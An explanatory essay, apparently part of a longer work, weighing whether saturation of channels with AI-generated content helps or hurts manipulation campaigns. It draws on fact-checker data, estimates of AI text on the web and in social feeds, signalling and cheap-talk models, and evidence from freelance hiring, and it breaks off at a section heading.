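# Does a flood of machine-generated content weaken or strengthen manipulation campaigns?

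## What the question asks, and how much machine-made content there is

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio and video on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it has cut the cost of a passable article or realistic clip to almost nothing, for newspapers and shopkeepers as well as propagandists. A manipulation campaign is an organised, deceptive effort to change what a public believes, feels or does. Investigators call the covert kind an influence operation. People who study manipulation campaigns disagree about how saturation affects them. A channel, such as a search page or a video feed, is saturated when machine-made items form a large share of what people encounter there.

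A flood of machine-generated content could plausibly strengthen or weaken manipulation campaigns. Propagandists who once had to pay writers and video editors can now produce far more for the same money, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that in experiments AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content. But everyone else can produce more too, and people who keep seeing fakes may stop believing strangers. In March 2026, only 3% of UK adults found it very easy to tell a genuine video from an AI-generated one, according to a poll in *A system under strain* (2026), the annual report of the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. People this unsure might disbelieve a fake or dismiss a true report.

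There are three competing views. The first is that abundant machine-made content makes audiences wary, so they place more value on reputation, provenance (checkable information about who made an item and how, and who has changed it since) and anything else that is hard to fake, which helps established outlets and hurts campaigns. The second is that abundance makes people tired of being sceptical and gives them an excuse to dismiss true reports, which helps campaigns. The third is that volume never limited campaigns, because they had plenty of material before AI but lacked people willing to believe it or pass it on.

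### What campaigns are after

Most people picture a manipulation campaign as an attempt to persuade, to make people believe a particular claim, such as that an opposition politician serves Brussels or Kyiv. *Flooding Reality*, by Paolo Cesarini, describes this charge as a staple of Hungary's 2026 election. Cesarini chairs the executive board of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers. Persuasion is harder when the audience discounts everything from unknown accounts.

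A campaign that aims to confuse people needs much less than one that aims to persuade them. It succeeds when someone concludes that nobody can know what happened in a battle, even if that person believes none of its stories, so the wariness that defeats persuasion counts as success. Cesarini thinks political campaigns increasingly aim at confusion, cynicism and disengagement, and Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, writes that in some cases "confusion itself has become the strategy". Both are judgements about intent, which outsiders have to infer from what campaigns produce. Contradictory stories could also come from several campaigns that do not coordinate, or from people seeking clicks.

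Distraction targets people's attention, mainly through flooding, which means publishing so much that unwelcome information is hard to find or to tell from the rest. Flooding requires a lot of content but hardly any credibility, so cheap production helps it directly. However, if other people have already filled a channel with content, the campaign's decoys have more to compete with.

A campaign can also fake popular support, which is known as astroturfing. This requires the appearance of many different people. AI can give each of them a separate voice, whereas older operations often gave themselves away by posting the same comment everywhere. Cesarini names Doublespeed, a venture-backed start-up, among the companies that now sell tools to manage accounts, distribute posts and simulate engagement. But a crowd loses its value to the campaign once onlookers assume that any crowd online is fake.

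The last political aim is to discredit true reports. Someone who escapes blame by calling real evidence fake gains what researchers call the liar's dividend. Saying "that recording is AI" takes no effort, and the claim becomes easier to believe as fakes multiply, whoever makes them.

A flood that left people believing nothing they saw online would defeat a campaign meant to persuade them, but it would achieve the aim of a campaign meant to confuse them. Many people who add to the flood have neither purpose. Cesarini describes opportunists who posted synthetic war footage during the 2026 Middle East conflict purely for advertising revenue, using the same material as the pro-Iran and pro-Israel networks. Their posts fill the same feeds, and fact-checkers count them together with everyone else's.

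### One message and a whole campaign

The effect of a single message can fall while the effect of the campaign rises. A campaign meant to persuade has a total effect of roughly *N* × *v* × *e*, where *N* is the number of items it publishes, *v* is the average number of views per item and *e* is the average shift in belief per view. Suppose cheap machine generation multiplies *N* by ten, competition for attention halves *v*, and wariness halves *e*. Each message then has a quarter of its former effect, but the campaign's total effect is two and a half times as large. If *v* instead falls to a tenth, because everybody publishes ten times as much and people have no more time to view it, and *e* still halves, the campaign gets the same number of views as before and half the effect.

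The formula is crude because it treats the fifth exposure like the first and leaves out the accounts that platforms delete. But it shows why an experiment on one message, which measures *e*, cannot answer the question alone. For a campaign meant to confuse people, *e* may rise as they grow warier.

Outside the laboratory, investigators can rarely measure *e* at all, so they record how far an operation travelled. A common yardstick is the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published in 2020 and which companies such as OpenAI use to rate the operations they expose. It has six categories:

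1. The operation stays on one platform and inside one community there.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without leaving its first community on any of them.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. It leaves social media, and mainstream outlets repeat it.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It brings about a policy response or some other concrete action, or it carries a call for violence.

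Up to the fifth category, the scale measures how far an operation spreads, and one can spread widely without changing many minds. An operation with a low rating can also do real damage in a small community that its operators targeted.

### What fact-checkers catch

EDMO's fact-checkers found AI-generated content in 20% of the disinformation they detected in March 2026, as Cesarini reports. It was an unusual month, with the Middle East conflict accounting for 39% of all cases. Many of those cases were invented battlefield scenes, although much of the rest was genuine old footage with a false caption. The AI share fell in April and May and rose again in June and July, according to *IA volta a ser muito utilizada para desinformar* (2026), a report by the Portuguese public broadcaster RTP. For September, EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) lists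 the five most widely circulated false stories in Europe. Two involved AI, which was used for scenes of floods in Nepal and Tibet and for some of the clips said to show Ukrainians being dragged to the front. In Britain, AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything that Full Fact checked by October 2026, as Joseph O'Leary writes in Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026).

These are shares of what fact-checkers chose to check. Full Fact published a little over 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, and at that pace nearly a quarter is fewer than 190 items a year. Staff pick claims of public interest, and a fabricated explosion probably appeals to them more than a misleading statistic, because it is striking and they can show it never happened. So the share could rise without any change in what the public sees. It could also be too low, because the best fakes go undetected.

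The number of items doesn't show whether they matter. For *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. People in Britain had seen these items tens of millions of times. The assessors judged 94 of them substantively false or misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. They thought 46 had substantive potential to cause a specific consequence, such as vigilante violence, financial loss or damage to health, and 66 had little or no such potential.

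The 46 is the more relevant number for persuasion and the 94 for confusion, because Full Fact argues that every substantively misleading item gives the public another reason to distrust information. The "potential" label comes from a harm-risk model, which is weaker evidence than a traced effect. The set, which Full Fact itself calls a snapshot, also includes scams and false chatbot answers, which may not be part of any campaign.

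The same goes for X. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 91,452 misleading posts that users had flagged through Community Notes, the platform's correction system. The AI-generated posts centred on entertaining content more often than the others. A good part of AI misinformation seems to be closer to a prank than to a manipulation campaign.

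### How much of the web is machine-written

The newest estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The paper estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text, true or false, that a language model had written or revised. The share was near zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

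Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, used the same archive and the same detection software and got a much lower number. They flagged 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, where Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% for pages in English only. Part of the reason is that detectors err in both directions. If *p* is the true share of AI pages, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *q* the share of human pages that it flags by mistake, then the flagged share is

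*f* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *q*, which gives *p* = (*f* − *q*) / (*s* − *q*).

Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages that the detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues estimate the share that is actually machine-generated. The detector flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, and it caught 72% of machine-generated text in one of the benchmarks Visokay and colleagues ran. Correcting Bestvater and colleagues' 10% for those error rates raises it to about 13%, still far below 32.8%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the detector threshold each team set and the pages it counted, since Visokay and colleagues dropped any page with fewer than 500 characters of text. For now, the most precise estimate the evidence supports is between a tenth and a third of English pages.

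Some of the estimates are less certain than their narrow error bars suggest. On pages that mix English with another language, which make up a quarter of the total, the detector flagged 28.5% of pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text. Visokay and colleagues put the AI share of such pages at 20.2% in August 2026, so their estimate depends heavily on the correction for false alarms. They had good reason to treat the early flags as errors, because a stronger commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same years.

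Machine-made content appears to be much more common in new material than on the web as a whole. The Pew team flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew cautions that they are not a random subset. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite ran three detectors over 55,400 English articles and classed about half of new ones as mainly AI-written, a share that has stayed flat since early 2025.

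The machine-made share of all pages can rise as new pages are added, even if the share among new articles stays flat, but this does not easily explain why the rise has sped up. The most likely explanation is that Graphite counts only articles. Visokay and colleagues trace about four-fifths of the growth to the least connected sites. These include the sites of a French roofing contractor and a dog-walking service in Louisville, so very little of that growth can be propaganda.

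People also see some pages more often than others. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on how many well-linked sites link to them, and found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier. The top tier has about 4% of the pages but 30% of the total PageRank, which can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend there. That person would meet less AI text than the headline 24%. The rate is near 6% on government and university sites. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit by Russell and colleagues that detected AI use in roughly 9% of American newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local outlets. Graphite adds that AI-written articles mostly don't appear in Google and ChatGPT, and it suspects that they get less traffic, though it hasn't measured this.

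### How much of the feeds

The best figures on social media exposure come from Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. In October 2025 the fact-checking organisation and its partners sampled posts on public-interest topics in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia, giving more weight to posts that more people had seen. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts in August 2026 and counted AI labels, including on posts found through risk-related keywords such as "war", "flood" and "trump".

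| Platform | AI images or video among misleading posts, October 2025 | AI labels among posts on risk topics, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | 24% | 11% |
| YouTube | 19% | 5% |
| Facebook | 7% | not covered |
| X | 4.4% | 1% |
| Instagram | 2.6% | 19% |

Instagram ranks last in one column and first in the other. The columns measure different things, ten months apart, and label counts are a poor guide to how much AI content there is, because a platform that labels more of its AI content will appear to have more of it. The first column gives AI's share of misleading posts only. Science Feedback judged about 25% of the TikTok posts misleading, so AI-made misinformation made up roughly 6% of the posts users saw there on those topics. The same calculation for X gives about 0.5%.

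Some estimates are higher. *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, by the video-software company Kapwing, classes 59% of the first 500 videos on a new TikTok account as "slop", its word for careless mass-produced AI content, and 21% on a new YouTube account. Each figure rests on one account and a loose definition. Kapwing's larger count, of 10,742 TikTok videos, is more useful because it shows how much the share varies by subject, with 57% of children's videos, 34% of health videos and under 2% of fitness videos.

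Rijsbosch and colleagues also checked 500 posts by hand. Of the 400 found through risk-related keywords, they judged 43, or 11%, to be deepfakes, meaning fabrications realistic enough for a viewer to take as genuine. They warn against reading this as a platform-wide rate. The deepfakes in the full sample had a median of 160,000 views and a mean of 8 million, so the less popular half received at most about 1% of the deepfakes' total views.

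## What a message proves once it is cheap to make

People on all sides of the argument use signalling theory to reason about how machine-made posts affect belief in everything else, which counts of those posts don't show. Signalling theory is a branch of economics about using signs that others chose to send to judge things you can't inspect.

### What makes a signal informative

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) begins with an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant will be. The employer can learn something from an applicant's education only if education takes less money, time or effort for more productive applicants. If it took the same for everyone, all applicants would get the same amount of education and the employer would learn nothing from it.

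In Spence's example, weaker applicants produce 1 and stronger ones produce 2. Each unit of education costs a weaker applicant 1 and a stronger one a half. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else, so reaching *y* raises an applicant's wage by 1. This costs a weaker applicant *y*, so weaker applicants don't get the education if *y* is above 1. It costs a stronger applicant *y*/2, so stronger applicants do get it if *y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education makes no one more productive in the example.

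The same reasoning applies to a publisher who wants readers to believe a report. If *B* is the benefit of being believed, *H* the honest sender's cost and *D* the deceiver's cost, a signal works when

*H* < *B* < *D*.

Suppose being believed is worth 5, and convincing footage of an explosion costs 1 to produce for a reporter who was there and 8 for a forger. The reporter gains 4 by producing it. The forger would lose 3 and so doesn't produce any, which means viewers can trust the footage. Economists call this separating, because honest and deceptive senders behave differently. If software cuts the forger's cost to 3, the forger gains 2. Both kinds of sender then produce footage, which economists call pooling, and viewers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

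This arithmetic assumes that both senders place the same value on being believed. A government at war might value it at 20, in which case a forging cost of 8 would never have deterred it, and viewers had no more reason to trust its footage before AI than after. Cheaper forgery matters most for footage that only pranksters and small campaigns would have wanted to fake, because the old cost deterred them.

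Honest senders can respond by sending more of the signal. If effort rises in proportion, two units of the signal take the reporter an effort of 2 and the forger an effort of 6, and the signal again distinguishes them. In principle, this works as long as each unit takes the forger more effort than it takes the reporter. But some signals, such as the fluency of a letter, can only be increased so far.

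*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models this escalation among job applicants who can buy AI help. Over some range, a weak applicant with AI can improve a letter at lower cost than a strong applicant writing by hand. A slightly better letter therefore doesn't prove that an applicant is strong, and a strong applicant may need to write a much better one. If that costs more than recognition is worth, strong and weak applicants can end up sending the same letter. Even when strong applicants stand out, the extra effort can outweigh all that AI saved. Applicants in the model can also offer evidence that AI is less able to replace, such as a supervised work trial, and strong applicants can stand out at the lowest cost by using that evidence first. The nearest equivalent in news is probably a named witness whom other reporters can call.

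### What happens to honest publishers

When buyers can't tell good products from bad, sellers of good products suffer too. Akerlof (1970) modelled this for used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. In the model, quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer. At a price of 1, owners only sell cars of quality 1 or less, which average 0.5. Buyers would therefore pay 0.75 for an average car, less than the price. The same shortfall appears at every price, so nobody trades, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

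Readers reward news publishers largely with attention and belief. If they trust every report equally, a careful report earns no more than a careless one but costs more to produce, so careful publishers have a reason to quit. Akerlof counted the loss of honest sellers as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose. Zhang and Zhang (2025) model a similar problem across a whole market in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*. In their model, AI replaces labour in producing poor content but only assists it in producing good content, so poor content becomes far cheaper while good content stays expensive. They prove that the market settles into a single "Polluted Information Equilibrium", which is inefficient partly because producers don't bear the harm they do to everyone else.

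Akerlof also listed remedies, such as guarantees, licences and brand names. Customers can retaliate against a brand by no longer buying it. Similarly, readers who catch a newspaper in a forgery may stop believing its later stories, whereas someone using a throwaway account doesn't need to be believed later. Saturation might therefore help established outlets, an idea that economists have since tested with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Akerlof warned that the institutions which solve the problem may also concentrate power, which has harmful effects of its own.

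### What talk can achieve when it costs nothing

Messages can be informative even when they take no money or effort to send. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what economists now call cheap talk, in which an informed sender can say anything without penalty and a listener then acts on the message. They found that the sender can convey more information when the two sides' interests are closer.

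We can calculate how much using a standard version of the model, which Wolitzky (2024) sets out in *Lecture 4* for students at MIT. Suppose a protest could have drawn any number of people from 0 to 100,000, with all sizes equally likely, and the organiser wants the public to believe that 10,000 more people came than did. The public knows about this bias. An exact figure is worthless, because the organiser would inflate it. But the organiser can credibly say whether the crowd was above or below 30,000. The public then guesses 15,000 if it hears "below" and 65,000 if it hears "above". If exactly 30,000 came, the organiser wants the public to believe 40,000, and both guesses miss that by 25,000. With a smaller crowd the organiser prefers "below", and with a larger one "above", so the organiser has no reason to lie. If the organiser wanted to add 25,000 or more, nothing they said could inform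 the public.

Some senders want the same reaction whatever the facts are. If a campaign wants people to stay home on election day, it will report chaos at the polling stations whether or not there is any. Wolitzky notes that talk carries no information when the sender always wants the listener to make the same one of two choices. But the listener has to know the sender's interests to recognize such talk. Once messages take no money or effort to make, their value depends on what the audience knows about those interests, and a covert campaign works by hiding them.

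Audiences can also compare several senders. Wolitzky shows that two informed senders can end up telling the full truth if the listener can respond to contradiction in a way they both dislike. This requires the senders to act separately, but a campaign that runs fifty accounts can make them all agree.

Most real communication falls somewhere between cheap talk and proof. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds to the cheap-talk model a second kind of message that is costly to falsify. As that cost shrinks, the results approach those of pure cheap talk. So making forgery easier need not destroy information all at once.

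### A worked example of saturation

The following numbers are only illustrative. A channel holds 100 true items and some fakes that look just like them. The reader is calibrated, meaning they know what share of items is true and believe each item with that probability. They see ten items at random.

| Number of fakes | Belief in any one item | Total belief placed in true items | Total belief placed in fakes | Of which, in the first ten fakes |
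| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.91 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.008 |

If *p* is the share of true items, the reader sees on average 10*p* true items and 10(1 − *p*) fakes, and believes each with probability *p*. Total belief is therefore 10*p*² in true items and 10*p*(1 − *p*) in fakes. Belief in fakes peaks when half of the items are fake. Up to that point, extra fakes gain more from exposure than they lose in credibility. Beyond it, total belief in fakes falls, and 1,000 fakes persuade no more in total than ten did.

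True items have no such turning point. From the top row to the bottom row, the number of true items the reader sees falls to a tenth, and so does belief in each one, so total belief falls to a hundredth of its original level. Extreme saturation should therefore hurt a campaign that wants people to believe its stories and help one that wants them to doubt accurate reports.

The last column follows a campaign that made the first ten fakes and then stopped. It becomes less effective at every step, because other people's fakes crowd it out and make the reader suspicious of it. The middle row shows a rise for fakers as a group, but any one campaign has to keep making more fakes to share in it.

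Science Feedback judged about a quarter of the TikTok posts in its sample misleading. In the example, that share is well below the point where belief in fakes peaks, so adding more fakes would still increase belief in them. The comparison is rough, because many misleading posts are easy to spot and few people's trust in a post matches the actual odds that it is true.

### When the assumptions fail

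If the reader never adjusts and keeps believing every item with probability 0.91, belief in fakes keeps rising, from 0.83 to 4.5 and then to 8.3. Too much caution also does harm. A reader who drops to 0.50 when there are only ten fakes reduces belief in fakes by about 0.4 but reduces belief in true items by 3.7.

People learn how much to trust a signal by finding out when they were wrong. Spence's employer sees whether a new worker is good or bad and revises what to expect from the next applicant with the same education. Someone who believes a false story about a foreign battle may never learn the truth. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, gave 81 people fluent texts, some accurate and some fabricated. With nothing else to go on, participants rated the fabrications 6.28 on average and the accurate texts 5.78, a difference small enough to be chance.

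The example also assumes that nothing marks a true item as true. Suppose 80 of the 100 true items carry a mark that no forger can copy. With 1,000 fakes, total belief in true items then rises from 0.08 to 0.73, and total belief in fakes falls from 0.83 to 0.18. But readers also become less likely to believe the 20 true items without the mark, because the probability they assign to any unmarked item falls from 0.09 to 0.02. If the mark is a well-known masthead, readers will believe established newspapers more and an honest witness with a new account less.

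*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a similar calculation for recordings, where the mark is a signed provenance record. If 30% of recordings are fake and 90% of genuine ones are signed, an unsigned recording is only 69% credible even with a strong detector. Without a detector, and assuming no fakes are signed, the figure would be about 19%, because every 100 recordings would include 30 unsigned fakes and 7 unsigned genuine ones.

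Some people can judge an item without any mark. In *Signaling to Experts*, Kurlat and Scheuer (2020) extend Spence's model to employers who differ in expertise. They find that some able workers skip the costly signal because better-informed firms hire them anyway. Residents of a town have this kind of expertise when they see a fake video of its high street.

Where no mark of honesty is costly for liars to copy, someone could create one. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) proposes "veracity bonds", deposits that publishers lose if a challenger persuades a jury that the content is false. The scheme is only a proposal, and it would depend heavily on how often liars get caught. If being believed is worth 5 and the deposit is 10, a liar who loses the deposit 60% of the time expects to lose 6, so lying isn't worthwhile. At 40%, the expected loss is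 only 4, so lying is profitable.

Exposure isn't random either, since people choose sources and platforms rank posts. Suppose a platform shows each of the 1,000 fakes a tenth as often as it shows a true item. The reader's feed is then half fake, as in the middle row of the table. Belief in true items recovers from 0.08 to 2.5, but belief in fakes also rises, from 0.83 to 2.5, because the reader trusts the cleaner feed more. Past the peak, a partial clean-up therefore helps both honest publishers and the fakes that readers still see.

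Finally, campaigns and platforms influence the share of items that are fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* acknowledges that its model ignores this and takes the share as given. For the forger from before, full belief is worth 5 and a fake costs 3. When readers believe items with probability *p*, a fake earns 5*p*, so forgers keep arriving until *p* falls to 0.6. With 100 true items, that means about 67 fakes. Readers' wariness limits the flood by making further fakes unprofitable. But if a fake costs only 0.5, forgers keep arriving until *p* falls to 0.1. Well before that, an honest item, which costs 1, no longer earns back its cost, so honest publishers leave, as in the used-car market. Wariness also doesn't limit people who want confusion, or who earn advertising money from views whether or not anyone believes them.

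### A signal that became cheap: job applications

The best test of the theory with real data comes from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses the internal records of Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT was released midway through that period, and in April 2023 the platform added its own tool for writing proposals.

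Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade proposals on nine criteria, giving most weight to whether the applicant had read the job description and tailored the proposal to it. Applicants who had copied almost the whole text from one of their other proposals got no credit for tailoring. Click records showed that before ChatGPT, applicants spent an average of about a minute and a half between opening the job post and applying, so reading the post and tailoring a proposal never took very long.

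The proposals still gave employers useful information about applicants. Freelancers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them more closely to the job, and among those who were hired, the ones with better proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A proposal that was one standard deviation better raised an applicant's chances of being hired as much as bidding $25.67 less.

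By 2024 that value had fallen to $14.85. Average scores had gone up, and proposals from the platform's AI tool scored 11.88 out of 18, compared with 5.16 for the average proposal before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, higher scores went with less time spent. Scores varied more than before, but employers had less reason to care about the differences because better proposals no longer predicted better work.

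Employers gave more weight to reputation instead. An increase of one standard deviation in the platform's reputation score, which depends mostly on past performance, had been worth $27.96 to them and was now worth $46.24. This may be because people rely more on known sources when messages become easy to produce. But the average number of applications per job also more than doubled, from 29 to 63, and the platform ranks applicants largely by reputation, so employers may simply have picked from the top of a longer list. Reputation was also a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that applicants' visible characteristics, including reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

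In a simulation of the market before ChatGPT, with written signals removed and everything else unchanged, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Employers came out about even because they got worse workers for less money. Workers bore the losses, especially the able ones. These are modeled effects of losing the signal completely, whereas the observed value of a good proposal fell by about 40%.

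Other hiring studies support the same conclusion. In experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, Columbia Business School reports, generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less-qualified ones by only 4–9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that AI improves weaker applicants' cover letters most but doesn't get them more interviews, because the improvements are in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

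### How far hiring resembles politics

An employer with 63 proposals is in much the same position as someone scrolling through posts about a war. Both face many strangers who are trying to persuade them, and neither can check everyone. Galdin and Silbert think the intent to persuade matters, because AI can improve communication when the writer only wants to inform, such as when an employer uses it to describe a job more fully.

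But employers have much better reasons to judge messages accurately. They lose money on a bad hire and soon find out about it, whereas one voter's mistaken belief does that voter almost no harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, citing Allcott and Gentzkow, notes that the people who see fake news are mostly those who were already on its side. Someone looking for support for their own side may not care what a polished post proves. Audiences will therefore probably discount cheaply made messages more slowly and less accurately than employers did.

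Freelancers also differ from the people who run manipulation campaigns. A freelancer earns a reputation by finishing jobs for paying customers, which is harder to fake than a following on social media. Every freelancer also wants employers to hire someone, so none of them gains if employers stop trusting all applicants, whereas some campaigns benefit when voters give up on the news.

### Models of cheap fakes and trust

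Some recent models include participants that Spence had no need to consider. In Vaccari's model, the company that sells the AI tool reacts to how strictly employers check. If employers check more, the company may switch from serving strong applicants to weak ones, and employers can end up knowing less than before. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) likewise treats regulators, AI companies and users as continually adapting to one another.

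*Verification Required* (2026) describes a persuasion game between language models in which the listener could pay to check some of the sender's claims. When fewer claims were checkable, or only some kinds were, senders did better and listeners did worse. Senders who mostly left things out did badly, because listeners grew suspicious of the omissions. These results may not carry over to people.

The model in *When Less is More* (2025) comes closest to a campaign that gains from disbelief. A sender sees a coin toss and reports it truthfully or lies, and a receiver believes the report or doesn't. The sender wins whenever the receiver ends up wrong, so a rejected true report is as good for the sender as a believed lie. The sender does best by being unpredictable, because the receiver can assume the opposite of whatever a constant liar reports. A coin has only two sides, so rejecting a false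 report reveals the result. Real deceivers have an easier task, because someone who rejects a false account of a battle still doesn't know what happened there.

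## The case that saturation weakens campaigns

Employers on Freelancer.com put less value on polished proposals once anyone could produce one. People who think saturation weakens campaigns expect audiences to discount polished posts the same way. They rely on the economics of signals, on a theory about how people decide what to believe, and on earlier floods of fakes that did less damage than many feared.

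### How people decide whom to believe

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from other people. Some assess whether the speaker knows the subject and means well towards the listener, and others assess whether the content is plausible. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide only because everyone pays some attention to everyone else and watches more closely when someone behaves oddly.

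The psychologist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, builds a broader case on this theory in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), where he argues that mass persuasion is difficult and that stories of widespread gullibility are wrong. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he explained that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average, because listeners who kept losing by it would evolve to stop listening. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013), Sperber adds that listeners' vigilance is a large part of why speakers are honest.

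Some well-known experiments seemed to show the opposite. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each was true. Participants distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true, as if belief came first and doubt took effort. But participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was, and the effect disappeared when other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father".

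Sperber and colleagues also report that people are bad at telling whether someone is lying from their manner, even when they are trained and the liar is three years old. If people are equally bad at judging pictures and text by appearance, vigilance must always have depended mainly on how plausible a claim is and who makes it, so better fakes remove less protection than they seem to.

The theory is weakest for the mass audiences that campaigns target. Sperber and colleagues concede that these mechanisms "are not geared to filtering information" that spreads through a whole population. A listener in a conversation may notice that two witnesses got their story from the same person, but people rarely notice this across thousands of posts, and someone running fifty fake accounts relies on that. Reputations can also spread circularly, with each person accepting them because others do. In the *Book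 Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* on the blog Traditions of Conflict, the reviewer agrees that people have greatly exaggerated human gullibility, but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

People can also be too vigilant. Mercier thinks the main problem today is that people reject accurate information, since nearly everyone who believes a conspiracy theory has also heard the correct account. His interviewer suggested that if no trusted outlet were left, we would see "mass indifference and mass stubbornness" rather than mass persuasion. Mercier agreed, though he expects trustworthy outlets to survive wherever people want the truth and governments allow it. Such stubbornness would still help a campaign that wants people to ignore true reports. Researchers have to test experimentally whether wariness goes that far, by measuring discernment, the gap between belief in true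 items and belief in false ones.

### Where trust might move

Once a convincing clip proves little, viewers have to consider who posted it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made this argument in a memo at the end of 2025, reproduced in *What Is Instagram's Adam Mosseri Really Saying in His Year-End Memo* (2026). He wrote that "authenticity is becoming infinitely reproducible". BetaNews' *Adam Mosseri suggests highlighting ‘real media’ rather than AI content* quotes him predicting that creators who stay transparent and consistent will stand out, and saying he wants Instagram to show users more about who is posting.

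Mosseri has a commercial interest in a future where people need Instagram to tell them whom to trust. Some of his advice also fails Spence's test. According to Engadget's *Instagram chief*, he wants creators to post unflattering images to prove that they are real, but software can make an unflattering picture as easily as a flattering one. Years of consistent posts are harder to fake, because nobody can publish them in the past.

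Mercier thinks trust always worked this way. If someone forty years ago had called a photograph in *The New York Times* a fake, he says, the natural reply would have been that *The Washington Post* had it too, not that photographs couldn't be doctored. He thinks trust depends on whose reputation would suffer if the item turned out to be false. Whether doubtful readers return to such outlets is a separate question that audience data can answer better.

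Physical presence is even harder to mass-produce. Mercier describes an experiment in which canvassers talked with people at their homes about trans rights for 20 minutes, which had a small but measurable effect on their attitudes. He finds it hard to imagine how anyone could do this at scale. A foreign campaign that had to send people door to door would lose most of the savings from AI and be much easier to catch.

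However, people can check the source and still be fooled. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2023 essay *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* describes a hoax that used an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other. But the account that posted it had a blue check mark on Twitter, which made it look like a news organisation, and several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers repeated the story. The stock market briefly reacted. The check mark had once been evidence of identity, but by then it was cheap and easy to get.

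In some feeds, a poster's identity barely affects what people see. The essay points out that TikTok's algorithm recommends videos based on their content, regardless of who made them, so a viewer sees a series of strangers and would have to stop and look each one up.

### Competing with everyone else's content

Even people who would believe a campaign have to see it first. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that the internet already holds more articles on any given subject than anybody will read, so attention is the scarce resource. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, add that only a limited number of things can go viral. Commercial AI content competes with propaganda for the same viewers. By 2023, some synthetic videos had tens of millions of views, and one popular TikTok channel showed invented car crashes with no political content.

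This competition reduces a campaign's reach, but it reduces the reach of news too. Suppose someone watches 100 clips a day, of which 2 come from a campaign and 10 are news, and AI entertainment then replaces half of each, leaving 1 campaign clip and 5 news clips. The campaign reaches this person half as often, but its share of what they see about politics hasn't changed. The flood would weaken the campaign relative to its critics only if it displaced a larger share of propaganda than of reporting. That might happen if people seek out news but only come across propaganda by chance, although committed partisans seek out propaganda too.

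Saturation could help campaigns that aim to distract. Mercier notes that when something goes wrong in China that might upset people, the government floods social networks with celebrity news and gossip. If feeds are already full of commercial AI content that is more entertaining than politics, a government gets some of that distraction without having to produce it.

### Propaganda as a display of strength

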